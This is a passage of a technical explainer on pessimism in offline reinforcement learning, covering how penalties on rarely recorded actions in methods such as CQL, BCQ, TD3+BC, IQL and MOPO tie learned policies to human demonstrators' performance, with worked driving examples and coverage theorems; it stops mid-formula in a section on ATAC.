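# Pessimism about poorly covered actions as a limit on surpassing human demonstrators

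## What does it mean to be pessimistic about actions that human data rarely cover?

In machine learning, pessimism is a rule for choosing between actions when there is much more evidence about some than others. A pessimistic system lowers its estimate of each action's value in proportion to how uncertain that estimate is, then takes the action whose lowered estimate is highest. The rule matters most for systems that learn from a fixed record of what people did, because they cannot try an unfamiliar action and see what happens. Pessimism guards against confident mistakes, but it may also keep the system close to what people usually do, and therefore close to their usual level of performance.

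### Learning to drive from a record

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. For a car in traffic, a *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the road ahead, and the vehicles nearby. An *action* is what the driver does next, such as braking or turning the wheel. Each action leads to a new state and brings a *reward*, a number that scores the result (a small positive number for progress, a large negative number for a collision). A *policy* gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s.

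A *value function* includes future rewards as well as the immediate one. The value of braking now, under a given policy, is the expected total reward from braking and then following that policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. The learner can compute it step by step, as the immediate reward plus the value of whatever comes next. If the values are accurate, the learner can improve the policy simply by switching to the action with the highest value in each state.

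Ordinary reinforcement learning is *online*, meaning that the system acts, observes the reward, adjusts its policy and acts again. If a car learned this way on a public road, its early attempts would end in collisions. *Offline* reinforcement learning avoids them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard form of the problem, in which the learner receives a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, and must produce the best possible policy without any new interaction. The people whose actions were recorded are the *demonstrators*, and the rule, or mix of rules, that produced those actions is the *behaviour policy*.

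*Behaviour cloning* is a simpler use of the same record: it copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compared the two approaches on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains millions of examples of human driving. A conservative form of offline reinforcement learning produced a more robust and successful driving policy than the best cloned one. This comparison was with policies that imitate human drivers, which is a lower standard than the drivers' own performance.

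To improve on the record, the learner has to do something different from it. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the driver had braked instead of swerving. The learner can answer these well from the record only for actions that drivers often took in similar situations.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

Any estimate from limited data contains some error, and the error can be very large for an action with few trials. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore selects for luck as well as quality, a problem decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) illustrates it with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. One action earns 1 on 99% of trials, and the record contains 10,000 trials of it.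 The other 999 earn 1 on only 1% of trials, and each was tried once. At least one of the bad actions almost certainly earned 1 on its only trial, which gives it a perfect average, while the good action's average falls just short of 1. A learner that chooses the highest average therefore picks a bad action nearly every time, even though the record contains abundant evidence that another action is excellent.

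Buckman and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between underestimating and overestimating an action's value. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good action is not underestimated. Overestimates are harmless only if they are small for every action, since one large overestimate is enough to make a bad action look best. More data about good driving does not help, because the dangerous errors concern manoeuvres that good drivers avoid.

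Driving adds a further difficulty because its decisions come in sequence. The learner computes the value of one action partly from the estimated value of the next, so an inflated estimate for a rare manoeuvre also inflates the estimates for the well-recorded actions that lead up to it. An online learner eventually corrects the error by trying the manoeuvre and receiving a poor reward, but an offline learner cannot try it. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which performance rose and then fell sharply during offline training, while the estimated values grew. Enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the fall.

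*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) isolated the effect of missing feedback by training pairs of identically built networks to play Atari video games. Both networks trained on the same data in the same order, but only one chose the moves. This active network learned to play, while the passive one generally did not. Across 57 games, their preferred moves differed in more than 75% of states on average. In a harsher version, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained active one and learned only from the original's continued play. Its performance still decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. Poor demonstrations cannot explain this decay, since the passive network was copied from its demonstrator.

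Overestimates explain only part of the failure in these experiments. When Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive network learn from the active network's values, the overestimates disappeared but most of the failure remained. They conclude that the deeper cause is that the network extrapolates wrongly to actions the data seldom contain, and that calculating values step by step then amplifies these errors. Consistent with this, the passive network did relatively better when the active one made more random moves, which gave the data more examples of alternative actions.

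### Three actions at a junction

For example, a car turning across oncoming traffic can wait for a wide gap (A), take a medium one (B) or dart through a narrow one (C). Each turn gets a score between 0 and 1 for speed and safety. The record contains 1,011 turns, and the penalty for uncertainty about an action is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears. The penalty uses a square root because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

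| Action | Trials | Mean reward | Penalty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for a wide gap | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| B: take a medium gap | 10 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C: dart through a narrow gap | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A naive learner goes by the mean reward and picks C. The pessimist picks A.

Suppose the one recorded dart was lucky and C's true average is 0.2. The naive learner then earns 0.2 a turn, while the pessimist earns 0.6. But if B's true average really is 0.7, the pessimist gives up 0.1 on every turn. The record would need 58 trials of B with the same mean before B's score overtook A's, and an offline learner cannot collect the other 48. Changing the size of the penalty would not make the learner choose B either, because C scores highest if the penalty is multiplied by any number below about 0.41, and A scores highest above that.

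The drivers in this record averaged 0.601 a turn, so the pessimist performs almost the same as they did. This result depends on the record being lopsided. If the drivers had split 1,000 turns equally between A and B, with the same means, the penalised scores would be about 0.56 and 0.66. The pessimist would then choose B every time and earn 0.7, compared with the drivers' average of 0.65. A pessimistic learner therefore stays at the demonstrators' level when the better action is rare in the data, but can surpass them when that action is common enough to measure.

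Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that adjust each action's estimated value by a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried. Subtracting the multiple gives pessimism, and adding it gives optimism, which favours untested actions. They found that within a suitable range of multiples, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the same worst-case guarantee. Pessimism does well when the record contains many trials of at least one good action. It does badly, and optimism does better, when all the well-tested actions are poor and the good ones are missing. Xiao and colleagues still favour pessimism when there are more than a few actions, because the cases that suit it are more common. Records of competent people fit those cases fairly well, since most of what a competent driver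 does is at least reasonable, but records of people who share a bad habit do not.

### Support, coverage and KL divergence

The *data support* is the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy takes with non-zero probability. All three actions at the junction meet that definition, but one trial of C is too few to estimate anything, so in practice the term means the pairs that appear often enough to measure. Whether a pair is well supported also depends on how much of the situation the state describes. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) points out that a car's path can be common in driving data on its own but rare in combination with the movements of surrounding vehicles. For example, a lane change that thousands of drivers made on an open road is poorly supported when a lorry is closing from behind.

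A policy's *coverage* is how well the data represent the states and actions the policy would visit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure it with a *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data do. At the junction, the coefficient is about 1.01 for always waiting, about 101 for always taking the medium gap, and 1,011 for always darting. A larger coefficient means the learner must infer more from a small share of the data.

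*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new policy π and a behaviour policy β in a given state, the formula is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [log π(a|s) − log β(a|s)]

The divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under the new policy than under the old one. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes. At the junction, the divergence from the drivers' behaviour is 0.01 nats for always waiting, 4.6 nats for always taking the medium gap and 6.9 nats for always darting.

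The KL penalty and the 1/√n penalty both count against rare actions here, but only the 1/√n penalty, which reflects uncertainty, shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the record grows a thousandfold in the same proportions, with B's mean still at 0.7 and C's settling at 0.2, B has 10,000 trials and its penalty falls to 0.01. A learner that subtracts 1/√n then switches to B. The KL divergence of that switch is still 4.6 nats, since the drivers' habits have not changed. The KL penalty depends on how far the learner departs from the demonstrators' behavior, however well it understands the alternative. Designers also use the KL penalty in training language models, to keep the model close to a *reference model*, usually one trained on human text.

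### Four ways to surpass a demonstrator

Whether pessimism keeps a system at human level depends on what counts as surpassing humans. At least four meanings are in circulation.

- Beating the average demonstrator. Cloning a mixed group of drivers reproduces the mixture, good and bad, and Buckman and colleagues note that imitation cannot improve on the policy behind the data. A learner that uses the rewards can favour the better drivers' choices.
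- Beating the best demonstrator. One driver may be excellent on motorways and clumsy in town, another the reverse. A policy that borrows from each in the right place outdoes both without a single new action. Levine and colleagues give a kitchen version: a robot that has made soup with onions and meat, and another with carrots and cucumbers, can probably make one with onions and carrots.
- Beating any recombination of the demonstrators' actions. The bar here is the *best covered policy*, the best one that uses only actions the data support, whether or not any demonstrator followed it throughout. Clearing it requires at least one action from outside the support.
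- Doing well with actions that no human would take. This concerns the means as well as the score. A manoeuvre can be missing from the record merely because the recorded drivers were cautious, though a rally driver does it every weekend. An action foreign to all human practice is a longer step, and the record contains no example of it to learn from.

A system penalized for taking poorly covered actions can still beat the average driver, and often the best one. But the penalty directly hinders the two more ambitious kinds of success, which depend on actions that are rare or absent in the data.

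### A fixed record and a learner that can practise

Two limits can produce that opposition, and the first is missing information. If no recorded driver ever took a faster route, an offline learner may have no way to discover it, and Levine and colleagues set this problem aside as one that no algorithm can address. Without the penalty, the learner would still lack the information and would be free to act on guesses, with the same results as in the 1,000-action example.

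The other limit is one that designers choose. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that an offline learner inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy, while an online learner creates its own by exploring. A car that could practise at the junction, for instance in a simulator, would soon collect the 48 further trials of B and enough trials of C to settle the matter. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a driving model this way, by trial and error after a first stage of imitation. If designers then use a KL penalty to keep such a learner close to human behaviour, a lack of data on the alternatives is no longer the reason. They may have good reasons, including safety, but they could also relax the penalty.

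We therefore have to consider how pessimism affects a system's ability to surpass human demonstrators separately for each meaning of "surpass". In each case, the system may fall short because its data lack the necessary information, or because its designers penalise departures from human behaviour that it could test.

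## How do offline algorithms apply the penalty, and which ones pull towards the typical human?

The 1/√n penalty at the junction requires counting how often each action appears in the record. Most real systems cannot rely on such counts, because a steering angle can take any value in a range and a camera almost never films the same scene twice, so nearly every state-action pair appears once or not at all. Offline algorithms therefore use substitutes that a neural network can compute. Some lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions, and some keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Others learn only from recorded actions, and still others build a model of the world and penalise actions whose results the model cannot predict.

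We can compare these methods using a small example. In one state, people take action A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. The true values are 1, 2 and 3, so people take the best action least often, and the average value of their choices is 1.11. Assume for now that the learner has estimated all three values correctly. Any preference for A then comes from the penalty alone, even though there is no estimation error to protect against.

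### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) builds the penalty into the values themselves. Write Q(s,a) for the estimated value of action a in state s. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train these estimates to minimise

α · (average Q of candidate actions − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared error of Q on the record)

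The candidate actions come from the policy being trained, or from a distribution that favours actions with high estimates. Minimising the loss pushes the candidates' Q-values down and pushes those of the recorded actions up, because the latter are subtracted. The squared error term keeps the estimates consistent with the recorded rewards.

For a common action, the two pushes roughly cancel. An action recorded once gets one small push up, too weak to offset the push down if the policy starts to favour it. An action that nobody took gets only the push down, and no recorded reward limits how far its estimated value falls.

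Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximises its return on the record minus α times a penalty. For a single decision, this penalty is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 over the actions the policy takes, where π₀(a) is the action's probability under the behaviour policy. This subtracts 0.11α from the return of a policy that always chooses A, 10.1α from one that always chooses B, and 99α from one that always chooses C. Always choosing C is the best of the three only if α is below about 0.011, even though the learner's estimate of C's value is exact.

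CQL therefore pulls towards the typical human and, like the KL penalty, keeps doing so as data accumulate if α stays fixed. But designers can weaken the pull by lowering α, because the α needed in theory to prevent overestimation shrinks as the counts grow.

### Holding the policy near the record

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, start with a rule for problems small enough to list every state and action. When the learner computes the value of the next state, it takes the maximum only over actions recorded in that state. The rule excludes actions that nobody took there, but it treats an action taken once the same as the most common one. If an action always has the same result in a given state, one trial is enough to learn that result, and the learned policy provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded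 state. If results depend partly on chance, a single lucky trial can make an action look better than it is.

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the version for larger problems, chooses an action in three steps. A generative model trained to imitate the recorded actions proposes n actions for the current state. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ to try to increase its estimated value. The learner then picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary value maximisation when n and Φ are very large. The proposals nearly always include common actions but seldom include an action recorded only once. They include an unrecorded action only if it is close to a recorded one or the generative model makes a mistake.

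*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) replaced the sampling with a cutoff for games with a short list of possible moves. The learner discards every action that is at most 30% as probable as the most common one. In the example, B is 10% as common as A, and C about 1%, so only A is left. The learner earns 1, less than the average person.

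Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested this version on nine Atari games, with data from a partly trained program that also made random moves. This version beat the other offline methods, but on most games it only matched the program's play without the random moves. They call this "something closer to robust imitation".

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduced a looser rule called BEAR. It trains several value estimates and maximises the lowest, while keeping the policy's actions within a set distance of the recorded ones. This distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is measured between two samples of actions. With only four or five actions in a sample, it depends mostly on whether the samples cover the same range, and much less on how often each action occurs. BEAR therefore gives common actions little advantage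 over moderately rare ones. An unrecorded action far from all the recorded ones breaks the limit, and an action recorded only once usually does too, unless similar actions surround it.

TD3+BC is simpler. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took an existing online algorithm, TD3, and added a behaviour-cloning term. The policy π(s) outputs a single action for each state, and training maximises the average over the record of

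λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is what the person did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this line as the core trade-off of the field, between improving on the data and staying near them.

*SelfBC* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows that the squared term pulls the policy towards the average recorded action in each state. Common actions dominate that average, and an action recorded once barely affects it. The penalty on an unrecorded action grows with its distance from the average. But the average can be an action that nobody took. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it, and only the value term can steer the car away.

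### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions at all. Shurui Liu's lecture notes on offline reinforcement learning set out its three steps. The learner begins by fitting one value V(s) to each state, using the recorded actions there and a lopsided squared error:

L(u) = |τ − 1{u < 0}| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The term 1{u < 0} equals 1 when the action is worse than V(s), and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, all errors count equally, so V is the average value of the recorded actions. At a higher τ, the better actions count for more, so V moves towards the value of the best ones. In the example, V is 1.11 at τ = 0.5, 1.55 at 0.9 and 2.05 at 0.99.

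The learner then fits Q(s,a) to the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next state. Finally, it clones the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), where β is now a positive temperature. A low temperature concentrates the policy on the best recorded actions, and a high one brings it close to plain cloning.

Each recorded use of an action supplies one training example, so common actions have many examples and unrecorded actions have none. An action recorded once can still have a very large weight if the result was good, whether through skill or luck. Implementations usually cap the weights to keep training stable.

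One-step methods evaluate and improve a policy only once. They estimate how well each recorded action turned out when people carried on as usual, then clone the recorded actions with more weight on the better ones. The estimate for an action recorded once rests on a single result, and these methods ignore unrecorded actions. Because the learner never evaluates its own improved policy, it can miss an action that leads to a good result only when later decisions are also better than people's.

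### Penalising uncertainty in a learned model

MOPO and MOReL, both published in 2020, train a model of the world from the record and then let the learner practise inside it. In MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, several neural networks predict the next state and the reward, each with a standard deviation. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then practises with the reward

r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

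where r is the predicted reward and u measures uncertainty by the largest of the standard deviations. MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, uses a threshold. If the networks' predictions for an action disagree by too much, the simulated episode ends with a large negative reward.

Common actions usually have predictable results and so receive a small penalty, though MOPO still penalises those whose results are inherently random. The penalty for an action recorded once or never depends on how well the networks can predict its results from similar cases. A turn slightly sharper than any recorded may therefore be acceptable, but not at twice the recorded speed. Once the predictions are good, common actions have no further advantage, so with enough data on all three actions in the example, both methods would choose C.

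This makes them the family with the least pull towards typical behaviour, but they rely on disagreement between networks to reveal errors. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a false prediction. Later methods that use learned models have also had mixed results. In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two of them scored below plain cloning overall on tasks with long delays and limited data.

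### Support constraints and density constraints

A *support constraint* excludes actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below some threshold, and lets the learner choose freely among the rest. A *density constraint* limits how far the learner's probabilities can depart from the behaviour policy's, so it also favours common actions over rare ones. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the recorded behaviour is close to random, and a density constraint makes the learner behave almost randomly too, even when the data are sufficient to find a good policy.

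The KL penalty is the standard density constraint, and its effect has an exact formula. For one state, the learner chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the weight on the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new policy

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = β · [log π\*(a) − log π₀(a) + log Z]. Substituting this for Q(a) turns the objective into

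β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β · log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*. It gives each action a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(value/β).

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.11 |
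| KL penalty, β = 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 1.32 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 2.81 |
| Support constraint | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

At β = 1, the learner chooses the best action, C, only about 6% of the time, even though it correctly values C at three times the usual action, A. The learner's odds of choosing one action over another are the human odds multiplied by exp(difference in value/β). People choose A 90 times as often as C, so C overtakes A only when β falls below about 0.44. If people chose C once in a million decisions and made up the difference by choosing A, C's share at β = 0.25 would drop from 84% to about 0.05%. An action that people never take has zero probability at every β.

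IQL's weighted cloning aims at the same distribution, with the temperature in place of β, so its final policy pulls towards typical behaviour even though its value estimates can lean towards the best recorded actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) counts CQL and TD3+BC as density constraints and puts IQL in a separate class of methods that use only recorded actions.

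BCQ is harder to classify. Mao and colleagues call it a support constraint, while Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argue that it implicitly keeps the learner's distribution close to the behaviour policy's. The number of proposals accounts for much of the disagreement. If a perfect imitator generates 10 proposals, they include C only about 10% of the time. With 100 proposals they include it 63% of the time, and with 500 more than 99%. BCQ therefore approaches a support constraint only when the number of proposals is large.

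Experiments suggest the distinction matters most when demonstrators are mediocre. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues replaced the sample-based distance in BEAR with a KL constraint and tested both on simulated robots. The KL version performed well in some cases, such as with data from an optimal policy, but did worse on data from a partly trained policy, even after hand-tuning.

Mao and colleagues also prove a ceiling for density constraints. If the KL divergence from the behaviour policy is at most 2ε, the learner's total expected reward can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most

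2R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount applied to each later step. The theorem ties the learner to the average quality of the demonstrations, but the ceiling is often too high to matter. With γ = 0.99, the formula allows an improvement of 20,000R√ε, while no policy can earn more than 100R in total. The ceiling then says something useful only for divergences below about 0.00005 nats. The stronger evidence that density constraints hold learners back comes from experiments and from the exact KL formula.

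The support constraint reaches 100% in the table only because the learner knows the true values. At the junction, a learner whose support constraint admits every recorded action would dart every time, because of the one lucky trial. With a KL penalty and β above about 0.06, waiting would remain the most likely choice because most drivers wait. Favouring common actions gives some protection against errors within the support, but it holds back rare actions that are good as well as those that only look good through luck.

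### Choosing the strength

Each of these methods has at least one setting that determines how cautious it is, such as α in CQL, the number of proposals in BCQ or λ in MOPO. Designers of an online learner can choose such settings by training several versions, trying them out and keeping the best. Fujimoto and Gu point out that such trials defeat the purpose of offline learning.

TD3+BC sets λ, the weight on the estimated values relative to imitation, to 2.5 divided by the average size of those values, so that the same setting can work for tasks with different reward scales. Performance was about the same with 2 or 3 in place of 2.5. On some tasks it fell at 1, which is closer to imitation, and at 4, which gives more weight to the estimated values. Discovering this required running the policies in a simulator.

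Liu, Bai and colleagues loosened the constraint in TD3+BC step by step and found a similar pattern. The policy moved steadily away from the data, while its performance rose and then fell. The estimated values are a poor guide to where performance peaks, because a weaker penalty leaves more room for overestimates. Choosing the setting with the highest predicted value therefore runs into the optimizer's curse again. Designers can use deliberately low estimates instead, but these tend to favour the policies that stay closest to the data.

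The best penalty strength also depends on how good the demonstrators were. In *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021) reimplemented leading methods and tested them on data ranging from random to expert behaviour. No method did best at both ends of the range. Performance varied most with the settings that control how far the learner treats the recorded behaviour as optimal. A strong pull towards the data suits expert demonstrations, but a designer may not know whether the demonstrators were experts.

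Deciding when to stop training raises the same difficulty. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline policies varied widely between evaluations near the end of training, while an online policy's performance had stabilized. An offline designer has to choose which version of the policy to use without seeing how any of them performs.

### Relaxing and adapting the constraint

Some algorithms try to remove the preference for common actions inside the support. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims for a support constraint, but enforcing a minimum density in every state proved impractical, so its method penalises low average density instead. This penalty can still favour a common action over a rarer one when both are well supported. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies its penalty only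 when the learner leaves the support, so inside it the learner can choose whichever action has the highest estimated value.

Mao and colleagues relax the boundary itself. When their method, ANQ, computes values, it allows actions that nobody took if they are within a certain distance of a recorded action, even one that appears only once. The distance is ε · exp(−αA), where A, the *advantage*, is how much better the recorded action is than the average for that state. The learner therefore searches more widely around people's poor choices than around their good ones. The method works best when small changes in an action have small effects, as they usually do for a steering angle.

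Other methods adjust the constraint during training. Liu, Bai and colleagues attribute excessive caution to the fixed reference policy, so SelfBC keeps the learner close to a slowly moving average of its own earlier policies. Through many small changes, the learner can move far from the demonstrators.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the recorded actions as the reference and learn how strong the constraint should be. Their method, ASPC, alternates between updating the policy in TD3+BC and updating the weight on the estimated values. It discourages updates that make those values jump or that sharply change how closely the policy imitates the data. When Tan and colleagues applied one setting to every dataset, the performance of carefully tuned methods collapsed. ASPC used the same configuration on 39 datasets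 and outperformed methods tuned separately for each one.

Han and colleagues go further and adapt the type of constraint as well as its strength. Their method, ACPO, uses the policy

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)ᵏ · exp(Q(a)/β)

At k = 0, the human frequencies do not affect the choice among recorded actions. At k = 1, the formula gives the KL optimum, and larger values of k shift the choice further towards the most common human action. In the example with β = 0.25, C's share is 98% at k = 0, 84% at k = 1 and 19% at k = 2.

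Training raises k when the learner's actions become too improbable under the behaviour policy, and lowers it when they are more probable than required. In the experiments, k often rose early, while the value estimates were poor, and gradually fell as the estimates improved. Han and colleagues still chose β separately for each benchmark, using 0.1 for simulated walking and running and 0.5 for a set of industrial and medical tasks.

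ACPO also needs a learned estimate of how probable each action is under the behaviour policy. Han and colleagues compared a simple estimator with a more elaborate one. On two walking datasets, the elaborate estimator gave too much probability to actions unlike those in the data, which weakened the constraint, and performance fell.

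## What is the best policy that a fixed dataset allows?

A fixed dataset limits how good a policy any learner can derive from it. Theorems about this limit bound the difference in expected total reward between the learned policy and another policy, the *comparator*. The bound is tighter when the data cover the comparator well. The easiest comparator to match is the behaviour policy, which produced the data. The best policy that the data cover well is a more demanding comparator, because it can outperform every demonstrator.

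### Uncertainty along the best path

For a single decision, the main argument takes one line. Suppose the estimate Q̂(a) of each action's true value Q(a) is wrong by at most Γ(a), and the pessimist picks the action â with the highest Q̂(a) − Γ(a). Then for any action a,

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2Γ(a)

The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its Γ, and the middle step holds because the pessimistic learner preferred â to a. Its choice is therefore worse than any action a by at most 2Γ(a), however uncertain the other estimates are. For a learner that picks the action with the highest plain estimate, the same steps bound the shortfall by Γ(a) + Γ(â), where â is now that learner's choice and may well be the action with the least evidence behind it.

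At the junction, if the 1/√n penalties bound the errors, the pessimist will earn at most 0.06 less than the value of waiting and at most 0.63 less than the value of the medium gap. Because the scale runs from 0 to 1, the second guarantee is almost uninformative.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to a sequence of H decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, then from any starting state x

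V\*(x) − V^π̂(x) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π\*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

The left side is the gap between the best policy, π\*, and the learned one, π̂. The right side adds up the uncertainty at each step h, averaged over the states and actions that π\* would visit. It leaves out manoeuvres that the best driver never makes, so poor coverage of them in the record does not matter. In a small problem whose actions have predictable results, each term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the record contains the optimal action at that point.

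Jin and colleagues also split any learner's shortfall into its causes. One is *spurious correlation*, which is the optimizer's curse, and pessimism eliminates it. Another is *intrinsic uncertainty*, the error along the optimal path, which depends on the data and which pessimism cannot remove.

To show that no other method can remove it either, Jin and colleagues study linear problems, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The penalty becomes

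Γₕ(s,a) = β · √(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ)

where φ lists the features of the state and action, and the matrix Λₕ summarises the features in the record. The square root is small when the record contains many examples with similar features. For any algorithm at all, Jin and colleagues prove, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the average shortfall is at least a constant fraction of that square root, summed along the optimal path.

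The guarantee and the lower bound differ by the factor β, which grows in proportion to d times H. With 10 features and 100 steps, that is a factor of 1,000 before constants and logarithms. A version that splits the data between steps replaces d with √d. So the theorem shows what the shortfall depends on, but a less cautious method could still do considerably better than the guarantee.

### From expert data to mixed data

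Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the limit through the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, C\*. It equals 1 if the demonstrators act optimally, and rises as the optimal policy's choices make up a smaller share of the data. For a single decision, C\* is 1 divided by the share of the data in which the demonstrators chose the best action.

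With N recorded trials, the pessimist's shortfall is then at most of the order of

√(C\*/N)

leaving out logarithms. This is the 1/√n penalty in another form, because N/C\* is the number of times the record contains the best action. If C\* is 2 or more, no method can guarantee a smaller order of error.

When C\* is below 2, copying the most frequent action is better than pessimism, because the demonstrators choose the best action more than half the time and a majority vote identifies it. If they choose it 80% of the time, the chance that it fails to win a majority in 100 trials is at most about 2 in 10 billion, while √(C\*/N) is still 0.11. When C\* is above 2, copying can fail completely, since some other action may be more common. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty strength gives a pessimistic learner the best rate in both ranges. A very heavy penalty makes the learner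 copy the most frequent action, which suits near-expert data.

Copying the majority can beat the average demonstrator because it filters out occasional mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake that most demonstrators make. At the junction, where the medium gap has a coefficient of about 101, a policy that copies the majority still waits, no matter how long the record grows.

The copier's advantage disappears when there are at least two states. With S states and one decision in each, the pessimist's shortfall is at most of the order of

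√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N

The first term is the error in comparing actions, and it vanishes when the data come from a perfect expert. The second accounts for states where the optimal action never appears in the data. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, for any value of C\*. A pessimistic learner can therefore learn from experts about as fast as one that copies them, without knowing whether the demonstrators are experts. For longer sequences, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove nearly the same result, but a gap remains when C\* is slightly above 1. They conjecture that pessimism is optimal there too.

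### Competing with any covered policy

These arguments don't require the comparator to be optimal. The one-line proof holds for every action a, and Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their pessimistic learner competes with any covered policy. Theorists call this condition *single-policy coverage* because the data need to cover only one good policy. A learner without pessimism generally needs *all-policy coverage*, which means data on everything any policy might do.

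A bound from Buckman and colleagues shows how the penalty moves a learner from one condition to the other. Let U(π) be the uncertainty about the value of policy π, and let α run from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). The shortfall is at most

min over π of [V\* − V^π + (1 + α) · U(π)] + (1 − α) · max over π of U(π)

The minimum is small if at least one policy is both good and well covered by the data, but the maximum is small only if the data determine the value of every policy, including the bad ones. When α = 1, the maximum term disappears.

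A policy can have good coverage even if nobody followed it from start to finish. Jiang and Xie explain why by contrasting two ways of estimating a policy's value. *Importance sampling* reweights whole recorded sequences by how much likelier they are under the new policy. If the demonstrators choose between two actions at random for 20 steps, the weight on one sequence can reach 2²⁰, about a million, and the estimate needs a correspondingly large dataset. Methods that use states only need the data to include the new policy's action in each state it reaches, and in this example the demonstrators choose that action half the time. These methods can therefore combine the strengths of different drivers, provided that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If one driver slowed down because of ice that the sensors missed, the combined policy may fail.

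### A guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrators

The promise of competing with the best covered policy depends on a well-chosen penalty. With a badly chosen one, the learner can do worse than the people it learned from. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called ATAC, which is pessimistic about the *improvement* over the behaviour policy instead of about the policy's total reward. For a policy π and a candidate value function f, the estimated improvement is

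L(π, f) = average over the record of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)]

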